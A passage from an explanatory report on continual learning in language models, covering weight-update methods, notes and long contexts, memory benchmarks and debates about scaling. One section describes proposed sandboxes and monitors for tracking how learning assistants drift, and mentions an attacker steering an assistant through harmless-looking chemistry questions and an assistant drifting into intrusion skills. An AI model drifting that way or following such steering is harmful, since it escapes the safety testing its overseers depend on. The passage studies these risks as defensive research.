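A single shared model that learned from all its users would avoid the storage problem, but one customer's secrets could enter its weights and turn up in another customer's answers. Removing them would be much harder than deleting a file. Bartlomiej Twardowski of the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona reported at Dagstuhl that removing a single concept from a model can change how it handles others that seem unrelated. Users could also teach a shared model to be racist, according to Transformer.

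Testing may be the hardest obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, because benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals apply only to one particular set of weights. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Gabe Goodhart of IBM adds that such a model could behave differently for different users, although customers expect what worked yesterday to work today. Repeating the tests after every update is expensive. Kanan and colleagues report that evaluating an updated model can easily cost more than updating it.

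*In-Cell Learning* proposes a way to train a model without changing its released file, though one of the eight steps in its argument is still open. Even if the method works, keeping the file unchanged would not fully restore the certificate. Customers care about how the model behaves, and if its behaviour has changed, the old test results may no longer apply.

Inductive Bias concludes that no company yet updates a model's weights live from user data at scale, though some products come close. In January 2026, Datawizz (2026) launched a service that turns records of use, such as an employee's corrections to a customer-support model's replies, into training examples. The service tests each update against real traffic before releasing it, and customers choose how often to run it, so the model learns in batches. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning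 feature in MVTec's image-recognition software for factories. That software has a much narrower job than a language model, so it has less to forget and needs less testing.

### Models that write their own training data

Most research on weight updates after release tries to improve one of three things: the data, the choice of weights to change, or the size of the change. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, work on the data. Their system, SEAL, works like a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam:

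1. The model reads a passage and writes out a list of its implications.
2. An algorithm trains a LoRA add-on on that list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of lists that led to good answers.

A model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any further training. Training on the passage itself raised the score to only 33.5%, while training on the model's own list raised it to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning had improved the lists, the score reached 47.0%, compared with 46.3% using lists from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. When the model was trained on 200 passages in a single run, it scored 43.8%.

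SEAL produced a real gain, but it is far from a solution. When the model learned passages in sequence, it gradually got worse at the earlier ones. Each trial list took 30 to 45 seconds to test because the system had to train and evaluate a whole model. The two rounds of reinforcement learning tested 500 lists, which would take roughly four to six hours if run one at a time. Every passage also came with questions and correct answers, which ordinary experience does not provide.

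### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues, at Meta and Berkeley, used a model in which one layer is a table of a million memory slots. The model looks up a small number of slots for each token. When it learns a fact, only the slots that matter most to that fact change. The method scores each slot like this:

score = (share of this batch's look-ups that go to the slot) × log((number of background batches + 1)/(number of background batches that use the slot + 1))

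The background is a sample of 1,000 batches of ordinary training text. If a slot appears in all of them, the logarithm is log(1001/1001), or 0, so the slot never changes, however often the new fact uses it. That slot probably holds something general, such as grammar. If a slot appears in none of them, the logarithm is about 6.9.

The researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, updating 500 slots at a time. Its score on a separate set of questions then fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they used LoRA and 89% when they trained all the weights. Part of the advantage came from using a different training algorithm for the slots, but updating slots still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same algorithm.

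This is the two-weight example on a larger scale, and it confirms that much forgetting comes from changing weights that the new knowledge doesn't need. But a searchable database can already store facts, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They want models that get better at tasks such as coding, which they didn't test. It is unclear whether a skill would fit into a few hundred slots, since it may depend on weights throughout the network. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), removes one practical barrier by adding memory layers to already pre-trained models, but its tests also used trivia questions.

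### Updating parts of a model at different speeds

Google researchers want to change the architecture itself. Their paper, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), compares a language model to a person with a form of amnesia who remembers the distant past and the present but can't form new long-term memories. In their analysis, the parts of a model that handle its context adapt to every token, while the parts that store its knowledge stop adapting when training ends. They propose adding a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks pick up new information but soon lose it, while slow blocks keep information longer. A fast block can partly relearn something it has lost, because a slower one may still hold it.

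According to IBM, their prototype, Hope, did better than a standard model and several alternatives on tests of language modelling and common sense. The researchers also tested it on learning a new language and answering questions about new text. But Hope had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Transformer notes that the tests did not cover picking up new skills in real-world settings. Liu told Transformer that the approach was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Behrouz doubted it would be enough for continual learning.

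Test-time training also changes a model's weights while it is in use, by treating each input as a small training set. For example, the model can practise on variations of a puzzle's examples before trying to solve it. This can help a lot with that puzzle, but many versions then reset the weights for the next input, so the model doesn't accumulate what it learns. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested one such version on a long sequence of company reports, and the model was never clearly more accurate than it was without this training.

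### Staying close to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to copy correct answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one new task (mathematics, science questions or using software tools) and checked it on six tests of older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the model's scores on the new task and hardly changed its scores on the older tests, but supervised finetuning reached similar scores on the new task only with a loss of older abilities.

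They explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the probability the original model gives to an answer and q is the probability after training, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all answers. One of their experiments shows why two equally accurate solutions can have different divergences. A small network sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it answers with any digit that is also even, or also odd, so any even digit is a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose it starts out answering "4" with 90% probability and "0" with 10%. Reinforcement learning does not push it to change these probabilities, because both answers get the full reward, so the divergence is 0. But if supervised training labels every even digit "0", the network may end up answering "4" with 1% probability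 and "0" with 99%, which is no more accurate but gives a divergence of about 3.8.

In that small experiment, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for language models. When the researchers picked the labels that required the least movement, supervised finetuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on how close the model stays to the original. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52 across several models and tasks. That would account for only about 27% of the variation, so how far a model moves only partly predicts how much it forgets.

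Reinforcement learning also has limits. It needs a way to score answers, and it can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes gives. No model would find Zorvathine's melting point by trial and error. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using a copy of the model as a teacher, with the new fact or a worked example in its prompt. The student, which doesn't see that material, learns to match the teacher's probabilities. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the student retained 27 to 31% of the earlier material when it trained on its own answers and 13% when it trained on the teacher's. Plain supervised training on varied examples did better, at 46%.

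*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, and none was best on every test. When the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn, self-distillation was the only method that left none of the three scores below its starting point. But when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia, self-distillation roughly halved its score on facts that had not changed. Reinforcement learning handled the Wikipedia updates better than any other method that changed the weights, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where much of the reward depends on luck. Staying close to what the model already learned helps when tasks are unrelated and hurts when facts change, so a continual learner would need some way to tell which situation it is in.

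### How to judge a claim that continual learning is solved

Claims that an AI system keeps learning differ in what the system learned and where the learning is stored. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) criticises many papers for claiming the best results in continual learning after testing only whether a network can recognise new categories. Recalling a fact is also different from getting better at a job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for AI agents, counts changes to the weights, to stored notes or to both, so an agent could pass it without any change to its weights.

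Evaluating a system's learning also requires checking how much experience it needed and whether the task was new to it. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Asawa pointed out that pre-training covers so much of the internet that it is hard to invent a task a leading model hasn't encountered in some form. If the model was already good at the task, a few examples may only have brought out that existing ability.

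To measure forgetting, *State of Continual Learning in 2026* recommends subtracting a system's final score on each earlier task from its best score on that task, then averaging the differences. If one task fell from 80% to 60% and another from 70% to 65%, the average is 12.5 points. A low average can be misleading. A system that learns nothing new may also forget nothing, so the average is meaningless without the scores on new tasks. The average also covers only the tasks in the sequence, so it would miss the 19 points that O'Neill and colleagues' model lost on unrelated questions.

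Finally, check the size of the model. Four of the experiments compare as follows.

| Experiment | What the model learned | From how much | Reported forgetting | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zweiger and colleagues | Facts in passages | One passage at a time, or 200 together | Earlier passages faded as new ones arrived | 7 billion |
| Lin and colleagues | Trivia facts | 1,000 facts, with paraphrases | 11% drop on separate questions | 1.3 billion |
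| Shenfeld and colleagues | Mathematics, science questions or tool use | Repeated attempts at tasks with a score | Little, on six older tests | 3 billion |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, self-distillation | Three unrelated tasks | 500 examples of each | None of the three ended below its starting score | 8 billion |

Transformer cites an estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the table. If Lampinen is right about scale, the same methods may cause less forgetting in a model that big. But each update would take more compute, and developers would have to check far more abilities for damage.

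## Whether long contexts, notes and retraining can stand in for continual learning

Updating a model's weights after release is still slow, costly and risky, so most AI products learn from use without changing them. An assistant can keep a long conversation in its context window, write notes for later, search its past work, or move to a new model when its developer releases one. If these substitutes work well enough, a system without continual learning in Patel's narrow sense could still master a job that takes months to learn.

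### Four substitutes in one job

Suppose an AI assistant starts drafting reports for a client in January, and she corrects it many times over six months. She wants the main finding first and dislikes bar charts, but in late March she mentions that her board likes them.

In-context learning works well while a session lasts. In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes writing an essay with a language model that produced four bad paragraphs in a row. After he rewrote one and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. The client's assistant would also lose what it had learned after each session, unless six months of work fitted into one context window.

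The assistant can use notes to carry a lesson from one session to the next. It writes "main finding first, no bar charts" in a file and reads the file before each report. For a recurring task, it can write a longer set of instructions, called a skill file, and open it only for that task. The researcher Daniel Paleka thinks continual learning requires little more than putting useful feedback in one general file and turning any section that gets too long into a skill. The hard part is deciding what to write down. If the assistant doesn't add the exception for the board, it will get the next board report wrong.

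Retrieval means searching old drafts and messages and putting the relevant ones into the context window. It can recover details that nobody thought to note, but only if the search finds them. For example, the search could miss the remark about the board, which might be in an email about travel dates.

A new model may need fewer corrections because it writes better in general, but it won't know this client's tastes unless her documents were in its training data. It will also lack recent public information. The training data for Claude Opus 4.6, which people were using in February 2026, ended in May 2025. Developers can retrain more often when all users teach a model the same thing. Patel gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and uses over 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions they accept. One client's preferences about charts provide far too little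 data for such frequent retraining.

Whether long contexts, notes and retraining count as continual learning depends partly on the definition. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: learning within a session, learning through an external store such as notes, and changing the system's own parameters. It excludes new releases because the developer makes those changes and the system doesn't adapt by itself.

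### How much text a year of work produces

The client's assistant could do without notes if its context window held everything. If it read and wrote 40,000 tokens a day, 250 days a year, it would need a window of 5 million tokens for six months of work and 10 million for a year. The daily figure is about 30,000 words, or roughly two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. A window of 2 million tokens would be full after 50 working days, in mid-March. The assistant would then have to drop or summarise its oldest material, including the January corrections.

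The result depends heavily on what the record includes. The daily figures in this table are assumptions, except the one for video, which follows from Patel's estimate that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

| What the record includes | Tokens a day | Tokens a year | Number of 2-million-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short daily notes | 500 | 125,000 | 0.06 |
| Text that a person would read and write | 40,000 | 10 million | 5 |
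| Everything an agent processes, including files, program output and its own reasoning | 1 million | 250 million | 125 |
| Eight hours of video | 8 million | 2 billion | 1,000 |

A year of ordinary office text is only about five times too big for a context window, and a few years of engineering might close that gap. A year of video, which matters for a job like video editing, is a thousand times too big.

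Memory is also a constraint. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes per token. Ten million tokens would need 3.2 terabytes, about 23 times as much as the model's weights. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough for about six clients with contexts that long at once. Newer designs need less memory per token, so 3.2 terabytes is probably too high an estimate for the models of late 2026.

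A model may also use text poorly even when it all fits in the context window. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones.

### Can context do the work of a weight update?

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, argued in February 2026 that in-context learning is almost all an AI system needs. He thinks the KV cache makes a model behave as if its weights had changed, and that in simple cases one layer does something very similar to one step of training.

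For example, suppose a model has to predict a job's fee y from its hours x, and has seen a 1-hour job with a fee of 2 and a 2-hour job with a fee of 4. It predicts w × x, where the weight w starts at 0. One step of training on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.2, moves w to 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2. The model now predicts a fee of 6 for a 3-hour job.

A simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that looks back at earlier tokens, gets the same answer without changing w. It compares the new job with each old one by multiplying their hours, then uses the results to weight the old fees: 0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6. In general, with a step size η, the two calculations are the same sum in a different order:

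(η × Σ y_i x_i) × x = η × Σ y_i (x_i × x)

The left side is training followed by prediction, and the right side is attention. If someone then deletes the two examples, the trained model still predicts 6, but the attention layer predicts 0.

Real language models have many layers and compare tokens in a more complicated way, so the match is looser. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the more basic objection that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. If so, context would be enough for the model to learn the client's taste in charts, since it already understands charts and boards, but might not be enough for a scientist's assistant in a field whose central ideas nobody had thought of when the model was trained.

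Hammond expects developers to find ways of turning a session's cache into a small change to the weights, which they could test before the next session. But he sees little to gain from this while companies release better models every few months, and he points out that leaving the weights unchanged avoids the privacy problems of storing users' data in them.

### The case for notes and past work

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his mind about continual learning in February 2026 after using two coding agents, Codex 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. When he gave Opus a complex project, it looked through earlier projects on his machine. He describes cases where it noticed that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier and planned for that step in the new project. Ball thinks software engineers pick up the same kind of insight over weeks or months on the job, and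 that an AI can do so without a breakthrough.

The example is a favourable one because the lesson was a single fact, already written down in files the agent could search. It doesn't show that the agent got better at data analysis. Still, much of what a new employee learns in the first six months is facts like these, such as which database is out of date, who has to approve a change, and why the last attempt failed.

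The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in the same month that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, that this would be "plenty good enough", and that it would be clear within the year. One of his reasons is that a company that trains its own experience into a model's weights has to repeat the work when a better model comes out, or stay one model behind. Notes don't have this problem, because the client's assistant could switch models in April and read the same file.

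Mowshowitz had already answered Patel's 2025 essay at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he is less sceptical than Patel about many of the obstacles. He adds that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again. That is an advantage over people, since a company can copy a good instruction file to a thousand assistants but has to train a thousand employees one by one.

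Models also have to distinguish relevant notes from irrelevant ones. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test with an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignored the note, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always brought it up. The essay predicts that notes and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and that models will use notes better as they become more intelligent, particularly if developers train them to.

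### Patel's saxophone lesson

Patel's main argument against notes is an analogy. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

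Patel has seen a version of this in software, where he admits that text works best. Claude Code summarises long sessions to free up space, and afterwards it often undid improvements he had worked hard to find with its help, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

The analogy is unfair to notes in one respect, because every student in it is a beginner, whereas a language model can already "play" and may only need to know what this audience likes. Patel's answer is the example of his video editors, who became very good by noticing many small things about what interests viewers and excites him. If they couldn't write all of that down, a model that relied on their notes would miss what they left out. But neither Patel nor his critics have measured how much of such knowledge people can put into words, and the amount probably varies a great deal between jobs.

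Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under the essay that ordinary finetuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use. He also thought that most useful tasks had some other bottleneck. In software, for instance, agents in June 2025 could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, which supports Greenblatt's view of what was holding them back in 2025. But it also means that the inability to learn on the job could account for more of what they still can't do.

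In his later essay, Patel adds that a good learner has to compress its experience. By his calculation, Llama 3 70B's weights store about 0.075 bits per token of training text, while its KV cache takes up about 35 million times as much per token of context. He thinks compression forces a learner to find general patterns, and that this is why people who remember every detail can struggle with abstractions. But notes compress experience too. To reduce 5 million tokens to ten pages, the assistant has to identify what the client's corrections have in common. So Patel's case against notes still depends on the claim that the important part of experience can't be put into words.

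Some experimental evidence supports his view. In the 2026 comparison of eight learning methods on a small model, the methods that only rewrote the model's prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks, because the prompt had become too specific to earlier ones. A much larger model might write a more general prompt.

### Why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage

The best-known attempt to measure this weakness is *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult.

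| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Memory storage has three parts: linking previously unrelated things (4 points), remembering the gist of stories and events (3) and remembering exact details (3). Typical tasks are to name a person the system met yesterday, summarise the ending of a draft it read yesterday, or format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts because neither had an appreciable ability to store new experiences. The total score rose by 30 points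 in two years, all of it from other abilities.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't accept long contexts and document search as replacements for continual learning. They call them "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. They argue that relying on a huge context window takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task needs days or weeks of context. That last claim is too strong for plain text, because 2 million tokens can hold ten weeks of it, but it is reasonable for an agent that processes a million tokens a day.

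*Continual Learning*, an essay about the score, objects that the paper gives little detail on how to grade each ability. It also distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. Most of the memory tasks test only recall, but the balance-sheet task comes closer to testing learning because the system has to apply a procedure it was taught.

The total is also open to question. The essay cites a proposal by Fourati (2025) to replace the simple average with a measure that penalises uneven abilities. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 0%. Which average is fairer depends on how far other strengths can make up for missing memory, which Patel and Mowshowitz disagree about. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind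 of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero for memory storage applies to models from 2023 and 2025. Newer models have had many other tests. After Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against a long list of proposed tests. It found evidence for several abilities, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the others.

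### Tests that ask what a model remembers

AISI suggests two tests for tracking how well models use context, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but gives no scores for either. LoCoMo consists of questions about long conversations between two people, spread over up to 35 sessions. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Some require combining facts from several sessions, some are about a fact that has changed, and some are about things the user never mentioned, to test whether the model replies that it doesn't know. The questions about changed facts resemble the client's situation, where the right answer in April differs from the one in January.

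A high score on memory tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval would show that an assistant can find and update facts about a user, but it would be little evidence of how the assistant would handle six months of work. LoCoMo's conversations average about 9,000 tokens and LongMemEval's standard histories about 115,000, so a current model can reread the entire history before each answer. The tests also don't measure whether the assistant's work improves because of what it remembers.

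### A test of learning from experience

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring learning. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

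Part of the problem was the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

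GPT-6 Astra then nearly completed the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores under both conditions, at different settings for how long it reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Only the notes it chose to keep | Reasoning kept, long history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
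| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The middle column is a fair test of Patel's saxophone lesson, because the player has little except notes from earlier attempts. Astra took good notes, in a compact code it invented for recording objects, rules and plans, and solved much of the test with them. But it did far better when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning, so the notes must have left out something useful. With only the notes, it also depended more on long reasoning, presumably because it had to work out again what it had worked out before.

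Patel is therefore right that notes lose information, but more context, including summaries of the kind he distrusts, made up for the loss without any change to the weights. With its reasoning kept, Astra at the maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median covers only people who finished the level, so the comparison doesn't favor Astra. Within a single session of these games, Astra needed less experience than humans to learn something new, although people have often said that AI needs far more.

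The games are much simpler than a job, as ARC Prize stresses. Their rules are fixed, their goals are closed-ended, and the player finds out quickly whether an action worked. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accepts Astra as a basic form of AGI but notes that what it learns "dies with the run". A harder test would have a model play a hundred related games in a row and check whether it needed fewer actions on the last ten than a fresh copy would.

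### Testing a system that keeps changing

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that even this kind of test should go further, because a system that learns has no single level of ability to measure. They describe the system by a state, z, which includes its notes, conversation history and weights. It answers a request x by drawing from a probability distribution, p(· | z, x). If z never changes, the developer can learn how the system will treat every user by testing it once before release. If z changes, two clients who started with identical assistants in January may have quite different ones by June.

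Safety tests can become outdated when an assistant's notes change, as well as when its weights do, so the substitutes for continual learning share this problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that works for a security researcher and becomes skilled at breaking into systems as a side effect. An attacker could also steer an assistant with a series of chemistry questions that each look harmless. Testing every user's assistant after every change would be impossible.

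They propose two tools instead. The first is a sandbox in which many copies of a system go through long series of sessions with simulated users. Testers regularly pause the copies' learning to measure what they can do and how they tend to behave. The second is a monitor, trained on records from the sandbox, that predicts how a particular user's system will change.

Both could fail. Small differences might grow until prediction becomes useless, as in weather forecasting. If the difference between two assistants doubled every week, a gap of 0.1% would exceed 100% after ten weeks. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. For instance, an assistant whose notes lead it to give short answers will mostly get feedback on short answers, and may never discover that the client would have preferred long ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't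 show that current systems behave in either way. They want developers to test today's notes and memory features to find out, and to choose designs whose changes are easier to predict.

Their aim is mainly safety, but the sandbox could also test the claims of Ball and Mowshowitz. Testers could put an assistant through six months of simulated work for one client and give it a new set of equally hard tasks each week, once with its notes and once without. If the notes only record preferences, their benefit should level off after a few weeks. If the benefit keeps growing and extends to kinds of work the client never explained, the assistant is learning the job.

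## Whether more scaling could supply what is missing

If notes and long contexts are not enough, AGI may need a system that keeps building new knowledge after release. Scaling could still lead to such a system in three ways. The ability might appear by itself in a large enough model, as in-context learning did. Engineers might add it with methods they already have. Or AI systems might become good enough at research to invent the missing method. An argument against one of these often does not rule out the other two.

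### Could continual learning appear by itself?

In-context learning is the optimists' best precedent. Transformer recounts that GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020, although OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text. Even Patel finds this encouraging. He reasons that if information could flow from one context window to the next, models might learn to use it as flexibly as they now use information within one, according to Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

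The precedent is weaker than it looks, because pre-training rewards learning within a document but not across documents. Picking up a pattern early in a document helps a model predict the rest, so training strengthens the weights that let it do this. The next document is usually about something else, so carrying over what the model learned would not improve its predictions. There is therefore no obvious reason for more pre-training to produce continual learning.

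Reinforcement learning could train a model to learn during a task. If the task is too long to complete successfully without learning along the way, scoring the final result rewards that learning. For example, if an assistant that drafts reports for one client handles about 5 million tokens in six months, ten thousand practice runs of that job would total 50 billion tokens. That is far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training, though each token takes more computation to process in a long context. Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. The developer would also need ten thousand convincing clients, each with preferences for the assistant to discover. A language model could play the clients, but the assistant would then learn to please a language model, whose preferences may differ from a real client's.

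Long tasks also make the score less informative. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), explains that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it finishes the task. The final score then applies to every step it took. After six months of work, it would be hard to tell from one number which of a hundred drafts had pleased the client. Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through whether the task is going well. He thinks they will make training more efficient, but that training without them could achieve the same results more slowly.

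### Sutton's case against language models

Supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on how methods that rely on computing power keep beating those that rely on built-in human knowledge, a pattern he called the "bitter lesson". Sutton himself does not think it favours language models. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that a system can learn continually only if its ordinary experience shows whether it did the right thing. Text doesn't provide that feedback, he says, because it shows a model what a person did in some situation, and the model learns to do the same. A language model can answer a question about what will happen next, but it does not change in response if something else happens.

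Patel replied that developers already give language models goals through reinforcement learning, and that a model trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a computer can work out the consequences of a step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. Patel also asked why learning from experience couldn't start from a language model. Sutton said this was possible in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, though he admitted he was speculating about why.

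Sutton's complaint about missing goals is strong against pre-training but much weaker against the whole current training process, which also includes a stage where a score defines success. His remaining argument is about the world outside mathematics and code. He and his former student Khurram Javed, co-founders of Oak Lab, develop it in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can have only rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. Creating synthetic training data for it would require experts who had already worked out how such a drone should fly, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts.

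The interviewers pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and he asked whether the only problems worth solving are those that justify a large team of engineers. That is a good objection to having engineers build a simulator for every job, but it would be much weaker if AI agents could build and correct the simulators.

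Sutton has also called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to apply enormous computing power to the internet's text, but he expects their dependence on that text to hold them back. This judgement is less sweeping than the title of Patel's interview, which has him calling them a "dead end".

### Byrnes and the missing linear algebra

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that continual learning won't simply appear. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million rounds of training. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it has to predict the program's next moves. To imitate the program's improvement, it would have to reproduce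 the effect of a million rounds of weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. He also thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between.

As a test, Byrnes proposes training a language model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A person could learn to answer them over weeks or months, because her brain would change as she read.

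His reason is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens, but not what higher layers did. Some concepts build on others. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, takes some grasp of matrix multiplication, which takes some grasp of matrices. If a model had 100 layers and needed ten to build each new concept on the previous one, it could stack only ten new concepts before it had to produce the next token. Concepts already in its weights would not use up layers this way.

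A commenter replied that the model can write down what it has worked out. Its output becomes part of its input, so it could explain matrices to itself in its own terms, then build on the explanation. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it understands quickly, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more text to the textbook, and that the model's own text won't help if no text can explain eigenvectors to it before it produces its next token.

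Nobody has run the linear algebra test, which would require pre-training a model from scratch on filtered data. The best related evidence is GPT-6 Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, where it had little but its own notes and could evidently build on them. But the games are made of familiar things such as objects, moves and goals, and Byrnes doesn't count new combinations of familiar ideas as learning. He says the same about software tasks that take a person eight hours, arguing that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. This reply can explain away almost any success. The linear algebra test is valuable because the concepts really would be missing from the model's training data.

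Byrnes warns readers not to infer from his argument that language models can't scale to superintelligence. He expects somebody to eventually invent real continual learning, using an algorithm that changes weights. He doubts that developers can achieve this by modifying the later training of language models, but he doesn't argue for that view in the essay. If he is right, continual learning won't appear by itself, and it remains an open question whether engineers could add it.

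### Would ordinary engineering be enough?

Several people at Anthropic have suggested that more scaling would supply what is missing. Dario Amodei said in mid-2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the obstacle is mostly economic because, as Mowshowitz also says, a business's own trained copy of a model soon falls behind the next release. On this view, products lack continual learning mainly because it isn't worth the trouble yet, and its absence is weak evidence that it is hard.

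A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed to one recent advance, Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana published in February 2026. It uses a second network, trained in advance, to predict the small weight changes that training on a document would produce, which avoids that slower training. Byrnes replied that such ideas were "cool" but fell short of continual learning in his sense, which requires a system to develop whole new ways of thinking, each built on the last.

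Javed calls the gap "absolutely" an algorithmic one, because most jobs provide a single stream of experience instead of the large batches from many users that Cursor trains on. Sutton nevertheless considers forgetting "totally curable" and describes two ingredients of a cure:

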